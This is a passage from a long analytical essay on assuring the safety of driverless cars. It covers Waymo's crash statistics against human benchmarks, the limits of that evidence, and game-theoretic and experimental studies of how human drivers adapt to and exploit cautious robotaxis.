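These figures are only an illustration, and they probably exaggerate the work. Most releases will change nothing that another car could detect. Under the scheme that Li and colleagues proposed, six makes would need six tests rather than 15, because each would be tested once against a strict reference car. But that test covers only reaction and braking. Nobody has an equivalent for standoffs, such as two cars hesitating at a left turn, so the number of pairs is still a fair measure of what remains untested there.

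### Evidence that arrives sooner

Developers can use serious crashes as evidence of safety without waiting for deaths. On the streets where Waymo operates, human drivers are involved in about 21 crashes with a serious injury or death per 100 million miles, roughly 20 times the national death rate. A fleet can therefore gather evidence on serious crashes about 20 times as fast as on deaths, and Waymo reports that its vehicles have 95% fewer of them than human drivers. Inferring a death rate from this requires assuming that serious crashes are as likely to be fatal with an ADS as with a human driver. That is plausible for ordinary city collisions, but less so for failures that human drivers seldom have, such as entering a closed construction zone at freeway speed.

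Simulation is faster still. Waymo (2021) reconstructed most of the fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, between 2008 and 2017, and simulated its own software in place of the drivers. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started it, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. These are impressive results on real crashes. But reconstructing crashes that humans had can show that an ADS avoids human mistakes, while leaving out any new mistakes that the ADS might make.

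In 2016, Kalra and Paddock recommended simulation and other faster methods, but warned that some uncertainty about safety would remain. They also wanted pilot projects and regulations designed to change as evidence came in. Most skeptics could accept that approach, because it involves learning about safety during limited use rather than assuring unlimited use beforehand.

### Licensing people without proof

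If the way we license human drivers is good enough, the skeptics seem to be setting machines an impossible standard. Learners do not have to drive 275 million miles before they are licensed. An examiner watches them for perhaps half an hour and then allows them to drive in snow, at night and in cities the examiner has never seen. The UK government describes its system as licensing drivers as competent and then holding them accountable for their actions.

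A short driving test works because the examiner knows a lot about people. A learner who can handle a roundabout almost certainly also knows that a child may follow a ball into the road. *The Safety of Autonomy* (2024) makes a similar point with the example of a drive from York to London. A human asked to make the drive fills in the many details that nobody specified, whereas the developer of an autonomous system leaves those decisions to a machine that may lack the understanding needed to make them. A machine's good performance on one task is therefore weaker evidence than a human's that it will do well on the next.

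The consequences of a mistake also differ. A bad driver endangers the people around one car, but a fault in an ADS is present in every car that runs it. A court can punish a driver, but the UK government says it will need new mechanisms that apply to the companies behind self-driving systems. The comparison with licensing shows that absolute proof is too much to ask, but not that a half-hour test, or its equivalent for software, would be enough.

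### Widening the limits in steps

In the University of York article, Burton proposes dealing with the open context by starting with a restricted set of situations that the developer can handle with high confidence, and expanding it as evidence comes in. The robotaxi companies have done roughly this. Waymo (2026) first included Atlanta in its safety analysis in June, and its later figures for the city are about as good as those for the cities already in the analysis. Each successful expansion gives some reason to expect that the next will succeed.

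Sataua reports that Waymo opened freeways to passengers in California in November 2025, after years of freeway driving, and has since had to withdraw from them twice. The failures caused no collisions or injuries, according to Waymo, so expanding step by step arguably worked as intended, because Waymo could withdraw. A developer can widen an ODD many times with this protection, but the final step to Level 5 removes it.

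Burton also warns that restrictions add requirements. A car that may drive only in good light must keep measuring the light, and it needs a safe response if the light fades sooner than expected. Expanding the ODD removes some of these boundaries, which makes the car simpler to operate in that respect.

The likely result is a Level 4 car with very wide limits, perhaps able to drive on most of a country's roads in most weather. Passengers might hardly notice the difference from Level 5, but it would still be large for assurance, because the developer could say which conditions its evidence covered and keep the car out of the rest.

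### Whether anyone needs Level 5

If wide Level 4 service is possible, Level 5 may not be worth the effort. *Regulating Robotaxis* (2026) argues, with qualifications, that robotaxis should replace the personal car as the dominant form of transport, partly because robotaxi fleets are likely to stay newer than cars in general and should therefore be safer. A fleet can also keep a car in the depot during an ice storm, whereas a family with only one car may need it that day. People in remote areas would benefit least from city robotaxis and have the strongest case for a car without limits.

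Supporters of faster deployment point out that human drivers kill people every day, so caution also does harm. Kalra and Groves make this argument in RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives*. It is a good reason to expand a service that already does better than human drivers on the roads where it operates, but it gives much less support to Level 5, for which nobody has such a record. Second Thoughts' *Human Drivers Will Kill 11 People While You Read This*, which strongly opposes delay, concedes that Waymo is far from ready to drive everywhere.

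No company has produced a Level 5 product. Abuelsamid (2026), in *State of Self-Driving in 2026 and Beyond*, found in February that no car on sale to consumers could drive itself everywhere without supervision. Waymo claims to be safer than human drivers, but only in the areas where it operates. Tesla is the company most closely associated with the goal of Level 5, and its chief executive, Elon Musk, said in July 2020 that it was very close. Tesla's cars had driven one million unsupervised miles when the Cybercab went into service. Even if none of those miles involved a death, that distance is only enough to rule out a death rate above 300 per 100 million miles, about 275 times the rate for human drivers.

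## Do driverless cars crash less among human drivers?

Deaths involving today's fleets are still too rare to draw many conclusions from, but ordinary crashes are frequent enough to compare. The best independent comparison comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that American car insurers fund. In July 2026, Teoh and colleagues reported that Waymo's driverless cars had 68% fewer crashes per mile than human drivers in the same four urban areas.

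### Sorting the crash reports

Since 2021, NHTSA has required companies to report crashes of their automated vehicles. Until June 2025, the rule covered almost any contact, so companies reported scrapes that human drivers would not report to the police. Human drivers leave about half of their crashes unreported, including a third of those with injuries. Comparing the companies' reports per mile with police-reported human crashes per mile would therefore make driverless cars look much worse than they are.

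Tows are not a reliable way to compare crashes of automated and human-driven vehicles, because companies collect any automated car that cannot continue by itself, even if it has only a damaged sensor. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, found 791 crashes in the federal data after which only the automated vehicle needed a tow, and 159 after which the other vehicle did.

Teoh and colleagues therefore read the descriptions. They started with 1,692 reports from July 2021 to December 2024 and removed duplicates, leaving 977 incidents. They dropped 239 that happened off public roads, happened while a human was driving, or were not really crashes, such as a parking gate's arm coming down on a car. Two more had no usable description. For each of the remaining 736, they asked whether a reasonable person would have told the police, ignoring the expensive sensors and the company's name on the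 side. At least two of the three researchers had to agree, and they discussed any disagreements. They answered yes or maybe for 159 incidents (22%) and counted every maybe as a yes. Waymo's cars were involved in 89 of these, 64 of them with no human driver in the car.

Only Waymo published its mileage, so the crash rate is for Waymo alone. Its cars drove about 50 million driverless miles, and human drivers drove about 222 billion miles in the same areas and years. Both mileage totals exclude freeways, which Waymo's driverless cars did not yet use. Each vehicle in a crash counts separately, so a collision between two human drivers adds two to the human crash count.

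| Urban area | Waymo's driverless miles | Waymo's crashes | Waymo's crashes per million miles | Human drivers' crashes per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 28.2 million | 31 | 1.10 | 4.63 | 76% lower |
| San Francisco | 16.0 million | 25 | 1.56 | 2.40 | 35% lower |
| Los Angeles | 5.2 million | 6 | 1.16 | 4.01 | 71% lower |
| Austin | 0.6 million | 2 | 3.60 | 3.48 | 3% higher |
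| All four | 50.0 million | 64 | 1.28 | 4.06 | 68% lower |

The overall ratio of 0.32 has a 95% confidence interval of 0.25 to 0.40, so chance is not a plausible explanation for the difference. The Austin result could easily be due to chance, because Waymo had two crashes there and human drivers would have had 1.9 over the same distance. With one crash, Waymo's rate would have been 48% lower than theirs. Waymo has since driven 21 million miles in Austin and reports 84% fewer injury crashes there than human drivers would have had.

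The San Francisco figure probably understates Waymo's advantage. The human rate covers the whole urban area, including Oakland, while Waymo drove mostly in the city itself, and crashes are generally more frequent on dense streets.

The researchers judged 308 of Waymo's 372 driverless incidents too minor to count, but the descriptions they used were short and partly redacted, and another reader might have judged some differently. They counted the other 64 as crashes. At the human rate, Waymo would have had 203, so its advantage would vanish only if the researchers had wrongly rejected 139 of the 308, or 45%. That seems unlikely, because across all companies the reports mention police involvement in only 16% of the incidents the researchers rejected, compared with 68% of those they were sure should count.

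### Hitting and being hit from behind

A developer can do much more to prevent its car from hitting other vehicles than to prevent them from hitting it. In two-vehicle rear-end crashes, Waymo's cars hit the vehicle ahead twice. Human drivers would have done so about 22 times over the same distance, so Waymo's rate was 91% lower. Other vehicles hit Waymo's cars from behind 13 times. The human figure is again about 22, because each of these crashes has one vehicle in front and one behind. Waymo's rate of being hit was 40% lower, but the interval for the ratio of Waymo's rate to the human rate runs from 0.35 to 1.03. Because that interval includes 1, there may be no difference.

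People have long suspected that automated cars stop in ways that surprise the driver behind. Favarò, Nader and colleagues (2017), in *Examining accident reports involving autonomous vehicles in California*, found that the most common crash in early tests was a conventional car hitting an automated one from behind. Automated cars were hit this way about twice as often as conventional cars. *Autonomous Vehicles*, a study of just 12 early crashes, found that when the other driver was at fault, it was usually because that driver had expected the automated car to behave differently. The automated cars had safety drivers. Companies also had to report every crash, however minor, so the doubling may partly reflect better reporting.

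Jang compared the types of crashes that automated and human-driven vehicles have, rather than how often they crash. This comparison doesn't need mileage data, so it can include every company. In rear-end crashes above a minimum severity, driverless cars hit another vehicle about 12 times for every 100 times another vehicle hit them. Human drivers hit another vehicle as often as they are hit. Without the largest operator, the driverless figure is 14 per 100, but the uncertainty interval then runs from 0 to 45.

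Jang used the recorded points of contact because the companies write the crash descriptions themselves. According to the contact data, the automated car hit the other vehicle or person in 26 crashes, but a language model that read the descriptions recognized only 7 of these. The IIHS study should therefore be read with caution, because its researchers also used the descriptions to decide who had hit whom. But their count of 2 against 13 is close to Jang's ratio, so the wording probably did not mislead them much.

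Waymo's own studies cover more miles. In 2025, Kusano and colleagues at the company analyzed 56.7 million driverless miles and found that, of 11 crash types, collisions between vehicles at intersections had the largest reduction. In September 2026, Waymo (2026) announced results covering 271.3 million miles through June. It estimates that its cars had 841 fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had, a reduction of 82%. The main crash types are below.

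| Crashes with a reported injury | Expected at the human rate | Waymo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between vehicles at an intersection | 404 | 15 | 96% fewer |
| Front to rear | 169 | 88 | 48% fewer |
| With a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% fewer |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | 97% fewer |
| Between vehicles side by side | 68 | 12 | 82% fewer |
| With a cyclist | 65 | 9 | 86% fewer |
| With a motorcycle | 43 | 8 | 82% fewer |

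Front-to-rear crashes make up nearly half of Waymo's total, but would make up only about a sixth of human drivers' total over the same distance. The table does not show who hit whom, but if Jang's ratio applied here, other vehicles would have hit Waymo's cars in about 78 of their 88 front-to-rear crashes. Human drivers would have been hit in about 85, half of their 169. The same calculation for front-to-rear crashes in which an airbag went off gives 30 for Waymo and 29 for human drivers.

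This estimate is rough because Jang's ratio covers several companies and ends in 2024. It suggests that human drivers rear-end Waymo's cars about as often as they rear-end each other, and that most of Waymo's reduction in rear-end crashes comes from not hitting the vehicle ahead.

Driverless cars could brake oddly and still have a rear-end crash rate close to that of human-driven cars, because they might prevent some crashes by slowing early and cause others by stopping unexpectedly. Jang found no sign of such stops causing rear-end crashes. The driverless car was already stationary in 52% of them, compared with 65% for human-driven cars. But in sideswipes between vehicles going the same way, the driverless car was stationary in 65% of cases, compared with 6% for human-driven cars. It may have stopped because it detected the other vehicle coming, or it may have stopped where the other driver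 expected it to keep moving. Crash reports rarely show which, so researchers would need recordings of the seconds before each crash, which the companies hold.

The intersection results support the view that each developer can assure its own system. Jang also found that crashes in which one vehicle turns across another's path, as in the left turn described earlier, make up less than half as large a share of driverless crashes as of human ones. A car that allows for how people drive can evidently cope with most human drivers at intersections.

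### Explanations other than better driving

The size of Waymo's advantage depends on which human crash rate it is compared with. For San Francisco, Waymo uses 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while Teoh and colleagues use 1.27. Waymo increases the police figures to allow for unreported crashes, and gives more weight to the parts of the city where its cars drive most. Both adjustments are reasonable, but together they make a very large difference. Waymo's latest rate for the city, 0.67, is about half the lower human figure. That comparison is unfair to Waymo, because Waymo's count includes any alleged injury while the human count includes only injuries in police records. Waymo still comes out ahead, so the choice of benchmark probably doesn't explain its whole advantage.

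Many of Waymo's cars also have no occupants who could be injured. In the IIHS study, 31 of the 64 cars that crashed were empty. Of the driverless crashes that Jang examined, 44% of those with a passenger in the car and 14% of those with an empty car caused an injury, compared with 66% of human drivers' crashes. Jang attributes about 42% of the gap in severity to empty cars. Waymo answers that its airbags go off whether or not anyone is inside, and that crashes with an airbag deployment in any vehicle are also down by 82%. Empty cars therefore cannot explain most of the reduction in injury crashes.

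Henry Liu of the University of Michigan objects that Waymo's cars have mostly driven on streets with speed limits of 35 mph or less (Zipper, 2026, *We Still Don't Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers*). In the IIHS study, 48% of Waymo's crashes happened where the limit was 25 mph or lower, compared with 8% of human drivers' crashes. However, 41% of Waymo's crashes happened in the dark, compared with 27% of human drivers' crashes. Nobody has published mileage by speed limit or light conditions for Waymo or for human drivers, so it is impossible to tell how much these differences help or hurt Waymo in the comparison.

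Liu also said in January 2026 that he had seen no unbiased and transparent analysis. The IIHS study has since supplied an independent one, although it still relies on Waymo for the mileage. The Argument's *We absolutely do know that Waymos are safer than human drivers* replied to Zipper that the evidence already pointed to a very large reduction in risk. The Argument has the better case on ordinary crashes in the cities where Waymo operates, but Zipper is right that the effect on deaths is still uncertain. Waymo's cars had been in two fatal crashes in their first 127 million miles and were not directly responsible for either.

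The human benchmark also includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. Teoh and colleagues defend using it because it describes how people actually drive, but add that a lower crash rate does not make a driverless car "safe". Streetsblog's *Waymo Surpasses The Way-Too-Low Human Driver Safety Bar* (2026) goes further and calls the standard itself unacceptable. A comparison with sober, attentive drivers would be more demanding, but nobody knows how many miles they drive.

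The insurer Swiss Re and Waymo studied insurance claims over about 25 million miles driven by Waymo's cars. Waymo's cars had 90% fewer injury claims than human-driven cars from model years 2018 to 2021, and 92% fewer than human-driven cars in general. Having newer cars with better safety equipment therefore explains very little of Waymo's advantage.

### Other companies' cars

The results may not hold for other makes, as the record of Cruise, General Motors' former robotaxi company, shows. Cruise ran driverless cars in San Francisco alongside Waymo until October 2023. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) compared the two companies' early crash rates there with those of human ride-hail drivers. Waymo's rate was lower than the human benchmark after about a million miles, while Cruise's was significantly higher after about 750,000.

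Cruise and Waymo also had different kinds of crashes. Teoh and colleagues found that side-on collisions made up 29% of Cruise's driverless crashes and 17% of Waymo's, while backing crashes made up 12% of Cruise's and 2% of Waymo's. Where each company drove probably explains some of the difference. Even so, Waymo's crash rate would have been a very inaccurate estimate of Cruise's in San Francisco in 2023.

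There is little data to compare for the companies operating now. Zoox had 10 crashes in the IIHS study that a person might have reported to the police, and a human driver was aboard in at least nine of them. An IIHS spokesman told Zipper that the data on Tesla's and Zoox's services are insufficient to draw any conclusion. Even if both companies published their mileage, a comparison would depend on the geography, the operating conditions and the operational design domain, as *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) points out.

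The three largest Chinese operators, Baidu, WeRide and Pony.ai, together had about 3,000 robotaxis in China, according to an analyst quoted in The New Republic's *Waymos Aren’t Going to Solve Traffic Deaths*. The American reporting rule does not cover crashes in China, so neither Jang's comparison nor the IIHS study includes those fleets.

### What a fleet's rate can hide

Nearly all the traffic around Waymo's cars has been human drivers, so the crash rate mostly measures how well the cars handle them. It might not reveal a serious mismatch with another make of driverless car.

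Suppose, hypothetically, that 1% of the vehicles a Waymo meets belong to one rival company, and that a Waymo is ten times as likely to crash when it meets one of them as when it meets a human driver. Waymo's rate would rise by 9%, from 1.28 to 1.40 crashes per million miles, which is still 66% below the human rate. If the rival's share of traffic later grew to 30%, Waymo's rate would rise to 4.7, above the human rate, even if neither company had changed its software.

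There is no evidence that any two makes are so badly matched. To find out, researchers would need to know how often cars of different makes meet and how often they crash into each other. Even cars from the same company sometimes collide. Teoh and colleagues mention two minor sideswipes between Cruise cars in the spring of 2023.

Waymo's comparison also leaves out crashes that a driverless car provokes between other road users. If a Waymo stops suddenly and the car behind it stops in time but is hit by a third car, the crash does not count because nothing touched the Waymo. This exclusion is fair because police records do not count a human driver who provokes a crash without being part of it, so including such crashes only for Waymo would make the comparison unequal. Companies may still have to report these crashes to NHTSA if somebody alleges that their car contributed, but there is no human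 rate to compare those reports with.

One could instead compare all crashes, including those not involving robotaxis, on streets with many robotaxis and on similar streets with few. The New Republic cites 2,896 traffic injuries in San Francisco in 2023 and 2,907 in 2025, but city totals are too coarse for this comparison because robotaxis are a small part of the city's traffic and many other things could have changed the total.

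The effect on a city's crash total also depends on how much traffic robotaxis add. If Waymo's injury crash rate per mile is 82% below that of human drivers and its cars drive two miles, one of them empty, for every human-driven mile they replace, injury crashes from those trips still fall by 64%. But if the passenger would otherwise have taken a train, the trip replaces no driving and adds some crash risk, even in a very safe car. Zipper reports that Koopman therefore considers deaths per person a better measure than deaths per mile.

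### From city streets to Level 5

Waymo's record shows that an ADS can drive among human drivers on busy city streets and crash much less than they do. This matters for Level 5 because a car that can drive anywhere would spend much of its time on such streets and need the same skills there. The record also weakens the argument that human drivers are too unpredictable for a machine to handle.

The record covers much less of the other kinds of driving people do. The IIHS study's comparison leaves out freeways, where human drivers in its four areas had 22% of their police-reported crashes. Of their remaining crashes, 20% happened on roads with limits above 45 mph. Waymo had no crashes on those roads, but without its mileage there, nobody can tell whether its cars drove well or hardly drove there at all. The record includes almost no driving on country roads or in snow. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless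 cars crash less often than people* (2026) quotes the institute's president, David Harkey, as saying that the cars are safer than human drivers "on a limited scale".

Waymo plans to publish separate crash rates for freeways once its cars have driven enough miles on them. Those rates will help test whether the advantage lasts at higher speeds.

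## Do human drivers change how they drive around driverless cars?

The crash record shows how Waymo's cars handled other people's driving up to mid-2026. A safety case also has to hold after that, when people may drive differently because they know how a robotaxi reacts. In the left-turn example, the developer assumed that oncoming drivers rarely accelerate hard toward a turning car. Suppose one driver in 1,000 does so when the developer records the traffic, but local drivers then learn that the robotaxi abandons its turn whenever someone speeds up. If the rate rises to one in 100, the car will meet ten times as many of these conflicts with the same software.

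*Considering human/machine interactions*, guidance that Bloomfield, Fletcher and Khlaaf wrote at the consultancy Adelard for the University of York, predicts that people will adapt to automated vehicles and that developers' models of human behavior will go out of date. It cites a poll which found that human drivers will "bully" cautious automated cars, though a poll records only what people expect to do. On a closed site where most vehicles drive themselves, staff may also get so used to automated vehicles that a human driver surprises them. Because these changes would probably be gradual, Bloomfield and colleagues want methods for monitoring them.

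### A game of Chicken at a narrow gap

Two cars approach a gap between parked vans that is wide enough for only one. Each driver can go or yield, and the table gives one driver's score for each outcome.

| | The other yields | The other goes |
|---|---|---|
| You go | 1 | −10 |
| You yield | 0 | −1 |

If the other driver goes with probability *q*, going scores (1 − *q*) − 10*q* on average, or 1 − 11*q*, and yielding scores −*q*. The two are equal when *q* is 1/10. In the mixed equilibrium, each driver goes one time in ten, and neither can do better by changing strategy alone. Both yield 81% of the time and both go 1% of the time. In two other equilibria, one driver always goes and the other always yields.

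If a human driver knows that a driverless car always yields, the driver scores 1 for going and 0 for yielding, so the driver's best choice is always to go. The driverless car then scores −1 every time. If two cars that always yield meet, neither moves.

Millard-Ball applied this reasoning to city streets in 2018. According to the summary in *Cut-In Gap Acceptance Toward Autonomous vs. Human-Driven Vehicles* (Alhuraish, Wang and Zhou, 2026), a car that always yields gives everyone around it a reason to take any available gap, so exploitation of such cars should become widespread. *Game Theoretic Analysis of Road User Safety Scenarios Involving Autonomous Vehicles* (Michieli and Badia, 2018) also examines whether pedestrians and human drivers could come to dominate the road.

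Yielding can make the driverless car less safe. *Rethinking Safe Control in the Presence of Self-Seeking Humans* (2022) gives the example of two cars meeting on a narrow road with gravel on either side. If the human driver keeps going at full speed, the driverless car has to keep its required distance by moving onto the gravel, where it may crash.

The same arithmetic suggests that the car could remedy this by occasionally not yielding. If a crash scores −*C*, the break-even probability is 1/*C*. People who regard a crash as 100 times as bad as having to yield should therefore give way if they believe the car will go slightly more than one time in 100.

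### What drivers do at intersections

Yang, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *Socially Adaptive Autonomous Vehicles*, tested how 50 drivers from New York City reacted to an automated car in a driving simulator. Each driver met the car 12 times at intersections with yield signs on both roads. The car matched the driver's speed on the approach so that both would arrive together. One version then slowed to a crawl before crossing, one never yielded, and one used a neural network trained on encounters between human drivers. Broaddus, DiPirro and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Driver Interactions with Autonomous Vehicles via Response Maps*, analyzed the same experiment and counted who crossed first.

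| Automated car's behavior | Encounters | Human crossed first |
|---|---|---|
| Always yields | 199 | 151 (76%) |
| Imitates human drivers | 200 | 116 (58%) |
| Never yields | 195 | 10 (5%) |

The drivers clearly adjusted to the car they met, but they took less advantage of the yielding car than the theory predicts, letting it cross first in about a quarter of their encounters with it. The twelve drivers who commented on this car said they were unsure what it would do because it kept rolling slowly toward the intersection. Drivers also rated themselves more hesitant with it than with either of the other cars.

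All three versions looked identical and came in random order, so nobody could learn that a particular car always yields. The experiment therefore measures first reactions, but exploiting another car in a game of Chicken requires knowing its habits beforehand. People who meet the same company's robotaxis every day have a much better chance of learning how those cars behave.

### Cutting in front of a Waymo

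Waymo has published recordings from its cars in several American cities. The recordings show how people drive around a Waymo and around each other on the same streets. Alhuraish and colleagues found 706 cases in these recordings of a human driver cutting in ahead of the Waymo and 3,172 of a human driver cutting in ahead of another human-driven car.

| | Ahead of a Waymo | Ahead of a human-driven car |
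|---|---|---|
| Median gap | 7.58 m | 9.57 m |
| Median gap, similar speeds only | 7.51 m | 9.25 m |
| Gaps under 10 m | 68% | 52% |
| Gaps under 5 m | 9% | 14% |

Chance does not plausibly explain the 2-meter difference, but the difference is small compared with how much gaps vary between drivers. The shortest gaps were also rarer ahead of the Waymo. How dangerous the cut-ins were depends on whether the gap was closing, and the paper reports inconsistent figures on this. It reports that the car cutting in was typically about 7 km/h faster, which would widen the gap, but also that the Waymo was going at least as fast as the other car in 91% of cases.

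Alhuraish and colleagues recommend that driverless cars leave an extra 2 meters of room when there is traffic alongside. This would give the car more time after a cut-in, but a longer gap is also easier to move into. They acknowledge that the long gaps that Waymo's cars usually leave may make the close cut-ins possible, in which case the drivers may not be exploiting anything.

A second study of Waymo's recordings gives little support to the idea of bullying. Chung, Talebpour and Hamdar (2025), in *Characterizing Lane-Changing Behavior in Mixed Traffic*, used an algorithm to sort 7,636 lane changes into two groups by how the cars moved, and called the gentler group "cooperative". By their counts, human drivers who moved in ahead of a Waymo did so cooperatively in 61% of cases, compared with 57% ahead of a human-driven car. When a Waymo changed lanes, the human driver behind cooperated, mainly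 by slowing down, in 32% of cases, compared with 25% when a human-driven car changed lanes.

The two studies do not necessarily conflict, because a driver can move gently into a short gap. Chung and colleagues present their work mainly as a method because the recordings contain inaccuracies, which is a reason to treat the results of both studies with caution.

Chung and colleagues also estimated what each driver stood to gain or lose. Only 4 of the 7,636 lane changes had the structure of Chicken for the driver changing lanes, and 54 had it for the driver behind. Chicken seems a poor guide to lane changes, though it may well describe what happens at a narrow gap or an intersection.

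### Following distance

The evidence on following distance is mixed. In *Automated-Truck Penetration Shapes Human Drivers' Car-Following Margins Near Motorway Ramps*, Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026) had 63 people each make separate drives on a simulated motorway, with automated trucks making up about 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% of the other vehicles, in random order. Drivers spent 28.5% of their following time less than 1.5 seconds behind the vehicle ahead when the share of automated trucks was lowest, and 18.1% when it was highest.

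Gaps lengthened because drivers spent more time behind trucks, not because they had become more cautious. People leave longer gaps behind trucks, and these drivers spent 48% of their following time behind one at the highest share, compared with 8% at the lowest. Behind the same type of vehicle, they kept the same gaps throughout. A developer that saw gaps lengthen in its monitoring data could easily mistake this for caution if it did not record what people were following. However, most of the drivers were under 30, and each drive lasted about eight minutes, which leaves little time for habits to form.

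*Human Driving Behavior when Interacting with Automated Vehicles* (Reddy, 2025), a thesis at Delft University of Technology, found some evidence that people drive closer to cars that look automated. In a simulator, people wanted to stop nearer to the car in front when it looked automated. In a Dutch field test, 18 drivers encountered a car made to look automated. They accepted shorter gaps when pulling out in front of it than with an ordinary car, and moved back in closer to it after overtaking, but there was no significant difference in how they followed it. If people do drive closer to real driverless cars, this has not obviously affected crashes so far, since human drivers appear to rear-end Waymo's cars about as often as they rear-end each other.

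### Eye contact, displays and marker lamps

Two human drivers can settle who goes first with a glance or a wave, but a driverless car has nobody in the driver's seat to respond. A driver in Yang and colleagues' study said that when they met Waymos at hilly intersections in San Francisco, both cars would stop for up to 30 seconds. Gestures and eye contact did not help, and the driver usually went first.

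Even so, people rely heavily on how a car moves. When Yang and colleagues asked the 50 drivers how they decide whether to yield, 46 mentioned who arrives first, 36 mentioned which way the other car is turning, and 30 mentioned its speed. A driverless car can make much of this clear by braking early or setting off firmly. *A Review of Virtual Reality Studies on Autonomous Vehicle--Pedestrian Interaction* (2024) notes that people saw late, abrupt braking as aggressive.

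Developers could also put a display on the outside of the car, and Bloomfield and colleagues mention messages such as "waiting for you to cross". In experiments covered by the 2024 review, pedestrians were more willing to cross when the vehicle signaled that it would yield. This should reduce hesitation, but that is only useful when crossing is safe. In five of the reviewed studies, the car slowed down in every trial, so a pedestrian who trusted it blindly would never have been wrong. A sign on one car also gives no information about the car in the next lane.

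A marker lamp shows that an ADS is driving, but not what it is about to do. In October 2026, a UN working party considered the first draft of a regulation on such lamps, according to GlobalAutoRegs. Under the draft, vehicles fitted with the lamps would need them at the front and rear. The lamps would come on automatically in countries that require them and stay off in countries that prohibit them. The European Commission and the Netherlands had reservations about the lamps' turquoise color.

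Japan wants the working party to finish the regulation without delay. It proposes a steady light that dims at night and goes off when the turn signal on the same side is flashing. Its discussion paper, which GlobalAutoRegs summarizes, cites surveys in Japan, Britain, the United States and Germany in which about 70% of respondents supported having a way to tell automated driving from manual driving. Japan's stated aims are social acceptance and easier traffic management and enforcement. The light would help police, but the surveys do not show that it would make other drivers drive more safely.

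### Whether a label helps or invites exploitation

In a simulator experiment that Reddy and two colleagues first published in 2022, people had to pull out of a side road into traffic that included automated cars. The researchers varied how cautiously those cars drove and whether drivers could recognize them.

| | Cautious automated cars | Assertive automated cars |
|---|---|---|
| Drivers could recognize them | Drivers took smaller gaps | Drivers took larger gaps |
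| Drivers could not recognize them | Drivers took larger gaps | Drivers took smaller gaps |

Reddy thinks that people who cannot tell automated cars from human-driven ones tend to imitate the traffic around them. People who can recognize an automated car respond to what they expect it to do, and how strongly they respond depends on how much they trust it. In the field test, drivers who had received positive information about automated vehicles moved in even closer after overtaking.

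The label therefore helped people predict how the cars would behave, and they took advantage of the cautious cars and kept clear of the assertive ones. When Reddy put these reactions into a traffic simulation in which 75% of the vehicles were assertive automated cars, keeping clear increased the delay for cars on the side road by up to 75%.

Not every study finds an effect. In an earlier pilot by TRL, a British transport research organization, drivers' impressions did not differ significantly with the type of vehicle, the number of automated vehicles, or whether drivers could recognize them. A few drivers felt more confident about pulling out in front of an automated car, but most decided by the size of the gap. TRL attributed this to people's lack of experience with automated vehicles and expected some drivers to adapt as the vehicles became common.

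With several makes on the road, a lamp could mislead people as well as inform them, because it would look the same on every make even though one developer's cars may yield much more readily than another's. A driver who has learned from hundreds of Waymos that cars with the turquoise light yield readily might pull out in front of a rival's car that yields less readily. The rival's safety case would then depend partly on habits people had picked up from Waymo.

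### What assertive driving gains and costs

A car can be far too cautious and still pass a safety test. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (2026) reports 120 runs in which the driving system Autoware.Universe followed another car. It passed because it never hit the car ahead, but its median following distance was 8.5 seconds. The assessment counts anything up to 2.2 seconds as normal or bolder. At 45 mph, 8.5 seconds is 170 meters, about four times the gap that RSS required in the earlier example. The assessment grades caution separately from safety, so a regulator could see both unsafe driving and excessive caution.

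Developers can make a car more assertive by training it on human driving. Yang and colleagues' experiment compared a car that imitated human drivers with one that always yielded and one that never did. The car that imitated people crossed first in 42% of encounters, compared with 24% for the car that always yielded, and drivers found it the least stressful of the three. Some assertiveness therefore seems to have helped both the car and the drivers. The car that never yielded crossed first in 95% of encounters, but 20 of the 50 drivers called it aggressive and 15 called it reckless. These ratings measure comfort, so a developer would still have to show that the more assertive car was as safe.

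A more ambitious method is for the car to account for its own effect on people when it plans. Yang and colleagues describe a 2016 system by Sadigh and colleagues that assumes drivers plan optimally and infers their goals from human behavior. The car predicts how a driver will respond to each action it could take, then chooses an action based on those predictions. User studies confirmed that such a car can influence what drivers do. The method's weakness is its model of the driver, because the New Yorkers who waited for a yielding car were not planning optimally, and a model fitted to drivers this year may be wrong a year later.

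Soni and Fox (2026), in *Pedestrians play chicken with an autonomous vehicle*, tested a small threat with a real vehicle. Their controller plays repeated rounds of the game Chicken as the vehicle and a pedestrian approach the same spot. On each turn the vehicle goes fast or slow. It becomes more likely to slow down as the distance shrinks, but there is always some chance it won't yield. For safety, the vehicle was limited to 0.2 m/s, about a seventh of normal walking speed, and the pedestrians had to take small steps.

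Twenty-seven people crossed 20 times each and won 57% of the conflicts. That figure means little, because the experimenter started the vehicle closer after each of their wins and farther away after each loss, which pushes the result toward an even split. People also behaved as if a collision, or a very close approach, were no worse than a three-second delay. Soni and Fox suggest that they were avoiding uncomfortable closeness as well as a collision. If so, a car might deter people by coming near them without putting them at real risk of injury.

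The pedestrians also knew that an operator on board could stop the vehicle. The operator did so three times, and each time the pedestrian admitted to testing them. Robotaxis have the same problem, because people know that the developer has designed the car to avoid hitting them and so have little reason to believe a threat.

A real threat would be hard to defend in a safety case because the developer would have created the danger deliberately. Suppose a car goes in 11% of its conflicts, just enough to make yielding the human driver's best response in the narrow-gap example, and one human in 100 fails to notice and goes anyway. Both would then go in about one conflict in 900, and most of those would end in hard braking rather than a crash.

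It would probably be better for the car to reliably go when it has priority and yield when it does not. In the game of Chicken, a human who expects this does best by yielding when the car has priority and going when it does not, with no need to choose at random. This works only if both agree on whose turn it is. Only four of the 50 New York drivers mentioned the rule of yielding to the car on the right, so a car that strictly followed that rule would surprise many people. The car must still brake for anyone who pushes in, and some people will take advantage of that.

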